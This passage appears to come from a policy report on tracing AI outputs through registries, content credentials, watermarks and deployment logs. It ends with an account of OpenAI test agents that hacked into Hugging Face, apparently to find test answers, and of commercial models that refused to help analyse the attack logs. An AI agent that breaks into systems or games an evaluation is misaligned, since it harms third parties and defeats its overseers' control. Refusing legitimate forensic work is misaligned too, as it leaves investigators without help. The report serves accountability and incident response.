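Developers object to the paperwork, and McKernon and colleagues accept that too much would slow development and discourage companies from complying. They reject quarterly reports, which the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, as a constant burden with little benefit. Grouping versions by model family also saves work, but it discards details that tracing needs. A registry could instead ask for one long description per family and a name, hash and release date for every version. A firm's release software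 could send the version details automatically.

Disclosing details of a model's training data and design could also help competitors, and disclosing its safety test results could show criminals how to misuse it. The proposal would therefore let the public check only whether a model was registered, and would restrict everything else to approved officials. This is too restrictive for tracing, because the patient's lawyer might confirm that the model was registered without learning whom to contact. The EU's decision to publish contact details seems better. Publishing hashes would also be fairly safe, since nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash.

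A central database would attract thieves even if it were closed to the public. McKernon and colleagues mention the location of data centres and the identities of people with access to a model as especially sensitive, and recommend strong protection against physical attacks as well as hacking. Keeping such details out of the database would be safer still, and investigators don't need them to trace an answer.

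Registration may also make people trust a model more than they should. The proposal would let developers display a logo showing that they had registered, and it describes one version of this as a "stamp of approval". Yet it sets no safety standard for models. China's regulators do review models before launch, but the system focuses on public opinion and social stability, so a filing number is little evidence that a model gives sound medical advice. A patient who saw an official logo on the clinic's chatbot could reasonably assume that somebody had checked the doses it recommends. A plain registration number and a contact address would be just as useful for tracing and less likely to mislead.

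## Provenance metadata and watermarks: marks carried by the output

Registries don't record what models produce, so an investigator needs another way to trace an output to the service that made it. Several AI companies now mark the output itself. Some attach provenance metadata, which is signed data stating how, when and with what tool a file was made. Some add a watermark, a hidden signal in the content that a detector can find. A company can also add nothing to the output and instead store a content fingerprint, a short code computed from the content, in a database so that it can match copies later.

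Suppose the clinic's chatbot can also make images. It sends the patient a calendar that shows methotrexate tablets on every day of the month instead of only on Mondays. The patient forwards the picture to a cousin, who posts it in an online group for people with arthritis. A pharmacist in the group spots the mistake and wants to know where the picture came from.

### How a Content Credential works

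The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. The signed record is called a Content Credential. Under the specification that C2PA publishes, the software that drew the calendar would build one in five steps:

1. It writes statements about the file, known as assertions. At least one must describe an action, such as "created" or "edited". Others can name the tool or include the user's prompt.
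2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture and adds the hash as another assertion. This ties the statements to one exact file.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with the software firm's private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to the firm.
5. It asks a separate time-stamping authority to confirm that the file and its credential existed at that moment.

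The pharmacist's software then checks each part. The hash no longer matches if somebody has erased a tablet from the calendar, and the signature fails if somebody has rewritten an assertion. A stranger could write new assertions and sign them with another key, so the software also checks that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

The time stamp is optional, but a credential without a trusted one becomes invalid when its certificate expires (C2PA, 2025). A lawyer who opens the file in a dispute two years later may therefore need the time stamp.

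If the cousin crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new credential and lists the original as an "ingredient". A program that doesn't support the standard leaves a gap in the history.

### Whom the signature names

The signer is usually the company that makes the tool. OpenAI tells users that its marks do not identify who created the content or why. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a credential that shows only that its model Claude processed the file. The pharmacist would therefore learn the name of the software firm, or of the company that supplied its drawing tool, but nothing about the clinic or the patient.

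An add-on standard, CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation sign as well. The clinic could use it to put its name on every image its chatbot generates. Signing this way is voluntary, so the standard mostly identifies people who want credit for their work.

If the credential on the calendar is valid, the firm's software signed this exact picture and nobody has changed it since. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the content is true. The dose on the calendar is still wrong, and the credential's assertions could be wrong too.

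### Recovering a lost credential

The cousin may well have posted a screenshot, which copies the pixels but not the metadata. Converting, editing or uploading a file can also remove the metadata. The investigator may still be able to use watermarks and fingerprints, because both depend on the picture itself.

Software adds a watermark by slightly changing an image's pixels in a pattern that people can't see. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), a decoder can read the pattern even after some alterations and usually recovers at least a reference number. If the firm keeps a copy of each credential in a database, the number identifies the right copy. For this reason, OpenAI puts both signed metadata and Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark in its images.

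A fingerprint comes from a simplified version of the picture, so minor edits barely change it. Unrelated pictures can also share a fingerprint, and Young and colleagues recommend that a person check each match. The calendar would certainly need this check, because a correct version with tablets only on Mondays might have almost the same fingerprint if the method ignores small details.

| | Signed metadata | Watermark | Fingerprint |
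|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the file, beside the content | In the content | In the company's database |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Often readable | Often still matches |
| After a one-pixel edit | The hash no longer matches | Usually readable | Usually still matches |
| What it can hold | Detailed history | Typically a short number | Nothing, but it can lead to a record |
| Who can check it | Anyone with suitable software | Whoever has the detector | Whoever can search the database |

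### Why text is harder to mark

People copy text out of a chat window without copying a file, so metadata rarely travels with the text. Office documents and PDFs can carry a provenance credential, and the C2PA specification now includes a way to embed one in plain text, but that credential is lost if someone retypes the chatbot's answer.

A text watermark survives retyping because it consists of the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the company's version of SynthID. A language model often has several suitable next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks between them using a random number. With the watermark, it uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can check whether its words fit the pattern.

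A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose an answer has 20 places where two words would do equally well, and the watermark key determines the choice in each. Text from another source would match the key in about ten places. It would match in all 20 about one time in a million (0.5²⁰), so a full match is strong evidence. If someone rewrites half of those places, about 15 will still match, and text from another source would match in at least that many about one time in 50. If a two-sentence answer has only four such places, text from another source would match in all of them one time in 16.

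Factual writing has fewer places where one word can be swapped for another. "Once a week" and "once a day" mean different things, so the words that harm the patient probably carry little or no watermark. This also makes a watermark poor protection against forgery. If somebody takes a long, correct answer from the chatbot and changes "week" to "day", nearly all of the pattern remains and the detector will still report a match. Anthropic warns that a match shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. To find out who put in the wrong word, an investigator has to compare the text with the service's log.

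Anthropic notes that six of its older models may not reliably produce the watermark if a deployer changes the settings that control randomness. A firm that sells a medical chatbot has a good reason to turn randomness down, so that patients get consistent answers.

### Adding a version or session number

As companies now use them, marks mainly supply the first of the five links, from the output to the service. A certificate also identifies one legal person, but not anyone else who shaped the output, such as the maker of a derivative model. Marks would need to carry more information to supply the links to the session and the version.

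Adding a version number is fairly easy. C2PA lets companies define their own assertions, so the software firm could include its release number or, better, a hash of everything on its version list. Young and colleagues describe a California law that would require providers, from August 2026, to include their name, the system's version and the creation date in a hidden disclosure. For text, a provider could use a different watermark key for each version and try every key when checking an answer. Each extra key adds another chance of a false match, so the check would need longer text.

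A session number takes more room. A service that gives a billion answers a day and wants a unique number for each one over six years needs about 2.2 trillion numbers, which takes 41 binary digits. Metadata can easily hold that many, and an image has enough pixels to hide them. But a choice between two equally good words can hold at most one binary digit, so a text would need at least 41 such choices, and more if the number has to survive editing. Most short answers couldn't hold it. The number would also be useless once the service had deleted the matching log.

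Version numbers reveal very little about users, because thousands of people share each version. Session numbers are much more sensitive. If all of a person's pictures carried the same account number, anyone who could read it could link them, including those posted anonymously. A new random number for each picture would prevent outsiders from doing this. The provider could still look up the account, and so could a government that obtained the provider's records or a thief who stole them.

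WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, complained that the second draft of the EU's code on marking gave no privacy guidance for signed metadata. It argued that companies would apply the rules inconsistently because people disagree about what counts as personal data in that metadata. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, the final code encourages companies to add more detail but to leave out "privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information" unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. A session number might well count as privacy-sensitive, since its purpose is to lead to an account.

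The best compromise for tracing is probably a random number that only the provider can connect to a session, with rules about who may ask it to. The pharmacist could then report the number without learning the patient's name.

### Twenty good results out of sixty

Young and colleagues tried to work out when these marks can be trusted. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in the standard's success, but the researchers are frank about its limits. They assumed near-ideal conditions, in which a company generates and signs a file on secure servers, uses all three methods, and keeps databases that connect them.

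The researchers then listed what a checker might find after various errors and attacks. The signed metadata can give three results: the hash matches, the hash doesn't match, or there is no credential. Watermarks and fingerprints can each give five, including a mark that leads to a missing record and a checking tool that fails. That makes 75 combinations. The researchers counted 60 unique ones as possible and sorted them into five verdicts, from "invalid" to "media validates".

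Only 20 of the 60 gave high confidence, all in one of two situations. Either the credential is still attached and everything in it checks out, or the credential is gone but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file. Both require the exact file that the company signed, so the cousin's screenshot would fail even if the watermark led to the right record.

The study counted kinds of result, not how often each occurs, so its count doesn't mean that one file in three passes. According to the study, most files will probably have no usable mark until more companies adopt C2PA.

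The standard is also stricter than an investigator needs. Young and colleagues asked what a website could safely show the public, and they also recommend giving forensic investigators access to the weaker signals. If a watermark in the screenshot pointed to the software firm, the pharmacist could ask the firm to compare the picture with its own copy.

Even a technically valid mark can mislead. Someone could use an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph, and the tool would attach an accurate, signed record of the change. If a website then labeled the photograph only "AI", it would look fake. Showing the original and the edited area would largely solve this problem.

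Someone with a stolen signing key could also pass off an AI image as a photograph, and checkers would accept it until someone discovered the theft and updated the trust list. A company could then be blamed for an image it never made, much as genuine serial numbers appeared on fake Ozempic. Keys are safer on a company's servers than on a user's phone or computer. C2PA certificates now record how secure the signing product is, but websites still have to decide how to explain this to visitors.

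### Two audits of social media labels

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether social media platforms recognise AI content. For its first audit, published in October 2025, it posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

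In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC then looked at which companies' marks each platform recognised.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Marks it recognised or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognised all content from Google and OpenAI, but not Meta's |
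| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognised all content from OpenAI, missed images from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed images from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Recognised some images from Meta, apparently doesn't read C2PA |

LinkedIn and Pinterest have the same score because each missed content from one of the three generators, but the causes differ. LinkedIn missed Meta AI's content, which is partly Meta's fault. Meta AI didn't attach Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. It used an older, unsigned IPTC tag that LinkedIn seems to ignore. Pinterest missed Google's content, which looks more like a failure of the platform. Google did attach a credential, but Pinterest couldn't interpret Google's more complex version. Instagram has the least excuse because it missed credentials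 that other platforms could read.

IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of mark. This would help in the short term, but the unsigned tag is much weaker evidence in a dispute because anyone can edit it.

The audits are good evidence that ordinary handling makes many marks ineffective, because Indicator used well-known tools and had no reason to hide anything. They are less informative about tracing. An Adobe executive told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data internally without displaying it, so a platform may know where a picture came from even when its users don't. The share of labelled posts also doesn't show whether a picture keeps its mark after someone downloads it from the platform, which an investigator would want to know.

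### The EU's duty to mark AI content

Until recently, companies chose whether to mark their AI outputs. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI systems to make their audio, images, video and text detectable as AI-generated, as far as technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a guide to the accompanying code. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes and some published text.

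The code is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply, while others have to convince regulators that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

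Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the main requirements. Most content needs at least two layers of marking, in practice signed, time-stamped metadata and a watermark, because no single method is good enough. Free-form text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Fingerprinting and internal logging are optional, although the first draft required them "where necessary".

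In the clinic's case, the software firm must mark the chatbot's output because it is the chatbot's provider. If the firm followed the code, the calendar would carry both layers. The written answer about methotrexate would probably have no mark, because a reply about one dose rarely reaches 150 words.

The code was written to help people recognise AI content, so the metadata only has to record whether AI generated or altered the content. It doesn't have to include a version or a session. Logging is optional, so the code doesn't guarantee the record an investigator would need next. Still, the signature helps the pharmacist by identifying a company.

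Signatories must also offer a way to check for their marks, normally for free. Currently, a checker who doesn't know which company made a text has to try each company's detector. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service that sends each query to the right one.

Access is another obstacle. Anthropic's text detector is still in a private preview for some business customers and for groups guaranteed unlimited use, including regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers. The patient or the patient's lawyer may therefore have to ask one of them to run the check. Anyone can use Anthropic's separate tool for checking files.

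### The objection that bad actors avoid marks

Someone who wants to cause harm can choose a tool that doesn't mark its output. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes that many image generators have little incentive to adopt the standards, and that OpenAI's marks don't cover the images those generators make. Open-weight models are especially hard to cover because text watermarking of the kind Anthropic uses is added when software picks the next word, a step that whoever runs the model can leave out. Young and colleagues expect skilled attackers, such as those working for governments, to be able to defeat all three methods.

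The usual reply, that most incidents involve ordinary people using ordinary tools, seems plausible. Nobody in the clinic's case wants to hide anything, and the faults in Grok and GPT-4o came from their makers' own updates. But recorded incidents are a biased sample, because an incident is harder to record if nobody can tell which tool was involved.

The reply also has a weakness, because in many ordinary incidents people already know which service they used. The patient has the chatbot open on the screen and doesn't need a watermark to identify it. Marks are most useful once content has moved away from the person who asked for it, as with the calendar in the arthritis group.

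For content like that, careless handling may lose more marks than deliberate evasion. Suppose 100 harmful AI pictures are circulating, 80 from tools that mark their output and 20 from tools that don't. If apps and platforms destroy the marks on half of the 80, investigators will have no marks to use on 60 pictures, 40 because of ordinary handling and 20 because the tools never added any. Persuading platforms to preserve marks would then help more than forcing every tool to add them. The balance would be different for organised fraud or propaganda, where most pictures might come from unmarked tools.

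An investigator can conclude little from a missing mark. The calendar might have come from a tool that doesn't mark its output, lost its mark in a screenshot, or been drawn by a person who misread the prescription.

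## Deployment logs: records kept by those who run the model

A watermark on the calendar could lead the pharmacist to the software firm, but the firm would still have to work out which conversation and version produced the picture, and whose login was used. It needs a deployment log for that, which is the record a host or deployer keeps of inputs, outputs, times, accounts and versions. Logs supply the second of the five links, from the service to a session and account, and the third, from there to a version and configuration. If they include the full text of each answer, they can also confirm the first link.

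### What one entry needs

Suppose the firm wants to reconstruct the answer that told the patient to take methotrexate every day. It needs eight kinds of information.

| Field | Entry for the methotrexate answer | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 21:40:07 on 3 February | Whether the answer came before or after that evening's update |
| Account | The clinic's customer number and the patient's login | Who received the answer |
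| Session | A conversation ID | Which earlier messages the chatbot was also responding to |
| Input | The patient's question, word for word | Whether the patient asked about methotrexate or a drug with a similar name |
| Output | The full reply | Whether the patient's screenshot is genuine |
| Version and configuration | The hash of the firm's manifest | Which model, instructions and settings produced the reply |
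| Tool calls | The search for a drug leaflet and the text it returned | Whether the model misread a correct leaflet or repeated a wrong one |
| Human approvals | Who released this version, and whether a nurse checked the reply | Who could have stopped it |

Timestamps help match records from different parties only if the parties' clocks agree. Suppose a clinic records logins, a firm records the chatbot's conversations, and the two sets of records share no ID. If the chatbot starts two conversations a minute and the clocks may differ by five minutes either way, about 20 conversations could match one login, whereas a shared ID would narrow them to one. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) includes a common identifier among twelve requirements for records that would let investigators later work out what caused a decision.

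The last field covers two kinds of approval, the decision to release a version, which points to a person inside the firm, and a check on a single answer. Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented hospital whose AI assistant drafts visit notes, and where patients with abnormal test results start waiting too long for follow-up. The hospital would need to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with few edits, since a doctor who signs whatever appears isn't checking it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions miss this kind of failure.

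Even with all eight fields, the firm may not be able to replay the answer exactly. It would also need the random numbers used to choose the words. Mahale notes that recording how a system derives these numbers takes no extra effort if its designers plan for it, but nobody can add the record afterwards. Turning randomness off doesn't guarantee an exact replay either. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab that Mahale cites, 1,000 identical requests with randomness off produced 80 different replies, because the calculation varied with how busy the server was. After the lab changed the software to fix this, all 1,000 replies were the same. An investigator who only wants to know what the chatbot told the patient can read the stored reply instead.

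### Making alterations detectable

A firm that expects a lawsuit could change "once a day" to "once a week" in its log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The logging software computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If somebody edits entry 5,000, its stored hash no longer matches. If they update that hash too, the hash of entry 5,001 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

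The firm could still recompute every later hash, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds for a million entries. It can't do this unnoticed if someone else holds a recent hash. If the firm emails its latest hash to the clinic every midnight, it can secretly rewrite only the entries it has made since the last email.

Checking one entry in a chain is slow, because the auditor has to recompute everything between that entry and the next hash that an outsider holds. A hash tree is quicker. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, is left. In a log of eight entries, an auditor who wants to check entry 3 combines its hash with three others:

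1. the hash of entry 4
2. the joint hash of entries 1 and 2
3. the joint hash of entries 5 to 8

If the result matches a root that the firm gave to an outsider earlier, entry 3 was in the log by then and nobody has changed it since. Each additional hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so 20 hashes are enough for 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰). At 32 bytes each, these hashes take up 640 bytes. The auditor doesn't have to read what other patients asked.

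Neither method can reveal an entry that the software never wrote. If the firm had switched logging off that evening, the chain would run unbroken from the afternoon to the next morning. The hashes also don't prove that an entry was true when the firm wrote it. Somebody else has to count the same events to find missing entries. If the clinic's website forwarded 412 questions on 3 February and the firm's log has 409 answers, three answers are missing from the log. The clinic can identify them only if it also kept the conversation IDs.

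### An audit trail for language models

Ojewale and colleagues have designed a log that covers a model's whole history. Small programs attached to developers' existing tools write an entry whenever someone trains, tests, releases or reconfigures a model. People also add entries for approvals, waivers of the normal rules, and formal statements, for example that the training data was properly licensed. All these entries go into one hash-chained log with shared identifiers, so an auditor could list everything that happened to the clinic's chatbot before 3 February. Companies that won't share their raw logs could publish signed references to them, along with a few non-sensitive details such as version names and hashes.

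The researchers also released a small Python library that implements part of the design. The library records a hash of each request and reply, the response time and, if the firm wants, a short preview of the text. The design's shared fields don't include a session, so the firm would have to add the conversation ID under "details".

They demonstrated the library with example code and a short sample log, then described how such a trail would help in two invented cases, the hospital and the bank's mortgage chatbot. They call the overhead modest but give no measurements, and they report no trial in a working company. This is reasonable evidence that developers could attach such a log without much effort, but it is still untested whether staff would record their approvals honestly, or at all.

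The library's chain also protects less than Ojewale and colleagues suggest. They write that an auditor who recomputes it can confirm that nobody has altered the log or cut it short. But if somebody deletes the last 1,000 entries, the remaining chain is still valid. And because the library doesn't use a secret key, anyone who can edit the file can also recompute the hashes to match. Outside time-stamping, which the design offers as an option, would largely solve both problems.

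The researchers acknowledge other limits. A trail shows the order of events but not their causes. A busy service can generate millions of records, and no one can follow an answer through several models and tools unless their logs can be matched.

### What EU law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use.

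The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For the other listed uses, from hiring to credit scoring, the provider decides what to record.

| Duty | Who has it | Minimum period | Applies from |
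|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | The system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep the logs it controls (Article 19) | Provider | Six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep the logs it controls (Article 26) | Deployer | Six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep technical documentation (Article 18) | Provider | Ten years | 2 December 2027 |
| Give authorities access to logs on request (Article 21) | Provider | Not specified | 2 December 2027 |
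| Investigate serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | Not specified | 2 August 2026 |

The amended law postponed the first five duties, among others. If the clinic's chatbot counts as a medical device, they don't start until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary of the amendment by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Providers must therefore already investigate serious incidents, but for at least sixteen months the Act doesn't require anyone to keep the logs they would need. Until a provider has informed the authorities, the same article also forbids it to alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes. This protects evidence that exists on the day of the incident, but doesn't help if the firm has already deleted the relevant conversations.

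Six months would be long enough for the patient who complains in the sixth week, but probably not for one who sues the following year. *Record keeping* explains that if another law requires a longer period, the longer one applies. The words "under their control" create another gap, because the clinic controls its login records and the software firm controls the conversations. Each could meet its duty in full without anyone having to keep the two sets of records together.

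The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, order a company to keep any data the office needs to check compliance (the text is on EUR-Lex). This power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms. The office could use it on a company like OpenAI, but not on the clinic's software firm, which built its chatbot on an unrelated company's model.

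### The draft logging standard

A technical standard could supply the list of fields that the Act leaves out. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards in ten areas, including logging, according to its *General FAQ*. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators will presume that companies that follow the standard comply with the matching part of the Act.

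The Commission gave the drafters of the standard little guidance on logging. Mahale found that the logging specification in its request is 32 words long and only requires the standard to cover everything in Article 12 of the Act. The Act itself relies on the standard for the details.

The draft, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026 (iTeh's *prEN 18229-1*), and the comment period ended on 20 August. The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has separate parts on events that indicate risks, events that indicate major changes, and events that help deployers monitor a system. The rules on storage, retention, protection and privacy together take up less than a page, so they may not settle how long a medical chatbot should keep its conversations.

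The draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging that had reached its final draft by June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to adapt their software before the logging duty starts.

To save time, the standards bodies have allowed AI standards to skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that any comments would then have to wait for the next version. If an expert pointed out in July that the logging draft omitted version hashes, the first published standard might still lack them. Outsiders can't easily check the draft because it is not public at this stage. Teresa Anjinho,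 the EU's Ombudswoman, has asked for more openness about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

### Promises to keep nothing

A complete log of a medical chatbot records what thousands of patients were worried about, so the clinic has good reasons not to want one. If the clinic's software firm had bought access to a model under one of the no-retention contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered, the company running the model would have no record of the methotrexate answer, and only the firm or the clinic could have kept one. Such a contract leaves logging to the customer, who may not realise it.

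A promise to delete chats later is weaker than a contract not to retain them, because a court can order a company to keep what it has stored. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve chat outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it. The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT and most business access through OpenAI's programming interface, including the chats of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It didn't affect customers with no-retention contracts, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025.

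An order like this would help the clinic's patient only if it arrived before the firm's 30 days were up. It is also a blunt way to preserve evidence, since the court made OpenAI keep millions of private conversations for one dispute. The firm could do much better by preserving a single conversation as soon as a patient complains about it. The patient would need to complain quickly and, ideally, have a conversation ID.

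### Three ways to keep less

A firm that wants to protect patients without giving up on tracing can delete early, encrypt the text, or store only its hash.

| | Delete after 30 days | Encrypt the text and keep it for two years | Store only a hash of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient complains in week two | Investigator can read the conversation | Investigator can read it if the key holder agrees | Investigator can check an exact copy that the patient saved |
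| Patient complains in month six | Nothing left | Same as in week two | Same as in week two |
| Finding other patients who got the same advice | Possible for the past 30 days | Possible only if somebody unlocks all the conversations | Practically impossible |
| What a thief gets | A month of conversations | Unreadable text, unless the thief also steals the keys | Hashes, from which a thief can guess short messages |

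Who encryption protects against depends on who holds the key. If the firm holds it, the text is safe from thieves but not from the firm's own staff. If each conversation has its own key and the clinic keeps the keys, the firm can't read any conversation without the clinic, and the clinic can in effect delete a conversation by destroying its key. But the clinic could also lose the keys, or refuse to use them for fear of being sued.

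A hash can show whether a copy is genuine, but one missing full stop spoils the match. A patient who has only a screenshot would have to type out the reply exactly. Hashes of short texts also offer little privacy. Anyone with a stolen log could hash "Take one tablet a day" and a few thousand similar sentences, then look for matches. Adding a secret random number to each text before hashing prevents this, but then the investigator needs the number too. Mahale would accept hashes in the main log only if somebody keeps the full content available for as long as the log.

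The firm could keep times, conversation IDs and version hashes for years, since a version hash contains no information about a patient's health, but keep the text encrypted and delete it sooner. At 200 bytes per entry, a chatbot that gives 1,000 answers a day would add 73 megabytes a year, so cost is no reason to delete these smaller fields. Mahale would keep the whole record for ten years, the same period as the technical documentation, but leaves open how this would fit with EU limits on storing personal data. Ten years seems hard to justify for the text of medical conversations.

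### Models on private machines

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no log unless they choose to keep one. They can remove any logging code, and a hash chain doesn't stop them from deleting the entire log file. The EU rules wouldn't change this, because people who use AI privately don't count as deployers under them.

A hospital that runs a model on its own servers to protect its patients is in a milder version of this position. It may keep excellent logs, but nobody else has a copy, and it is also the party an injured patient would sue.

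### Logs that only the owner can read

Even a patient who knows which company to ask depends on that company's willingness to look. The clinic's patient might give the software firm an approximate time but no conversation ID. Someone would then have to spend an afternoon searching for records that could be used against the firm. If the firm said it found nothing, the patient couldn't tell whether it had searched thoroughly, or at all. Gilead was in a similar position when it asked Safe Chain for a pedigree.

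Showing the conversation ID on the patient's screen would probably help the most. The firm could then look up the record directly instead of searching for it, and would need to explain why if it couldn't find a record whose ID it had issued. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest recording who inspects the evidence and when, so that a regulator could check whether anyone had inspected it.

Article 21 will let authorities demand a provider's logs, but it doesn't give patients that right. EU data protection law already entitles people to a copy of their own personal data. That copy should include the conversation, if the firm still has it, but probably not the hash of the model that generated the replies.

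## AI agents: from an observed action to the account behind it

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending messages, browsing websites or running code, without a person approving each step. The patient with the wrong methotrexate dose could name the clinic whose chatbot gave it, but the victim of an agent often can't name anyone. Suppose an agent keeps booking the clinic's appointments under invented names and cancelling them an hour beforehand. The clinic has the names, email addresses and times, and can see that the requests come from a rented server. The host running the agent's model has a log that ties every step to an account, but it doesn't know that anything is wrong, and the clinic doesn't know which host to ask.

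*Who Owns This Agent?* points out that the model's host sees what goes into and comes out of the model but not what the agent then does, while the victim sees the agent's actions but not the model or the account behind them. Human attackers leave a similar gap in the evidence, which investigators can often close with platform records, payment trails and court orders. The paper argues that this works for single incidents but is too slow for the number of incidents that agents could cause.

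### Two investigations of one attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well two of its models could hack, and the agents apparently went looking for the answers to the test.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | The agents are active outside OpenAI, and reach Hugging Face's own systems on 11 July |
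| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models did it |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and could reconstruct most of what they had done. Yet it said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it didn't know which model was behind the attack, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight. It reported the attack to the police but couldn't name a suspect.

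Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the logs. It first tried commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that these were Anthropic's models. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

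OpenAI had the other half of the evidence but didn't know it. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it thought it might itself be one of the victims. Its alert two days later came from a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI's technical report says that nothing at the time suggested a connection with Hugging Face.

### Three clues that matched

OpenAI's investigators found that the agents had been storing files in someone's account at another company, which the technical report calls "Organization 1". The files included credentials (digital keys) for Hugging Face, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had taken them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, describes this as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible.

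Hugging Face then reported two more matches. In its own investigation, it had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server.

None of these clues would have been conclusive alone. The agents had found some of their credentials on public web pages, where another attacker could have found them too. They had got into the Organization 1 account with leaked login details, so someone else could have been using it. And an attacker can mention another company's server to mislead investigators. But an unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to match on all three. OpenAI's report similarly says that the credentials made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident, and that the other clues strengthened the connection.

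### Luck and goodwill

The alert that led to the match came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, which the technical report says played no part in the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had nothing to investigate a week later.

Hugging Face was also lucky to retrieve some of the agents' logs, while stopping them, from the outside machine they had used to launch the attack. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it used those logs to reconstruct the attack.

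The match also depended on both companies being open with each other. Hugging Face told the public about the attack within days and told OpenAI what it had found. OpenAI could have deleted the stored files and said nothing. Schneier remarks that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. In that case, the two companies might never have shared their findings.

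OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it did not have to look for a customer account, as it would normally have to. If a customer had been running them, OpenAI would still have had to find the right account among all the others active that weekend.

### Bystanders who looked like suspects

The outside machine ran on Modal, a cloud company, and early reports said the agents had got into Modal's systems. On 29 July, Hugging Face edited its account to say the agents hadn't compromised Modal's infrastructure. They had taken over a program that one of Modal's customers had put online and that anyone could use.

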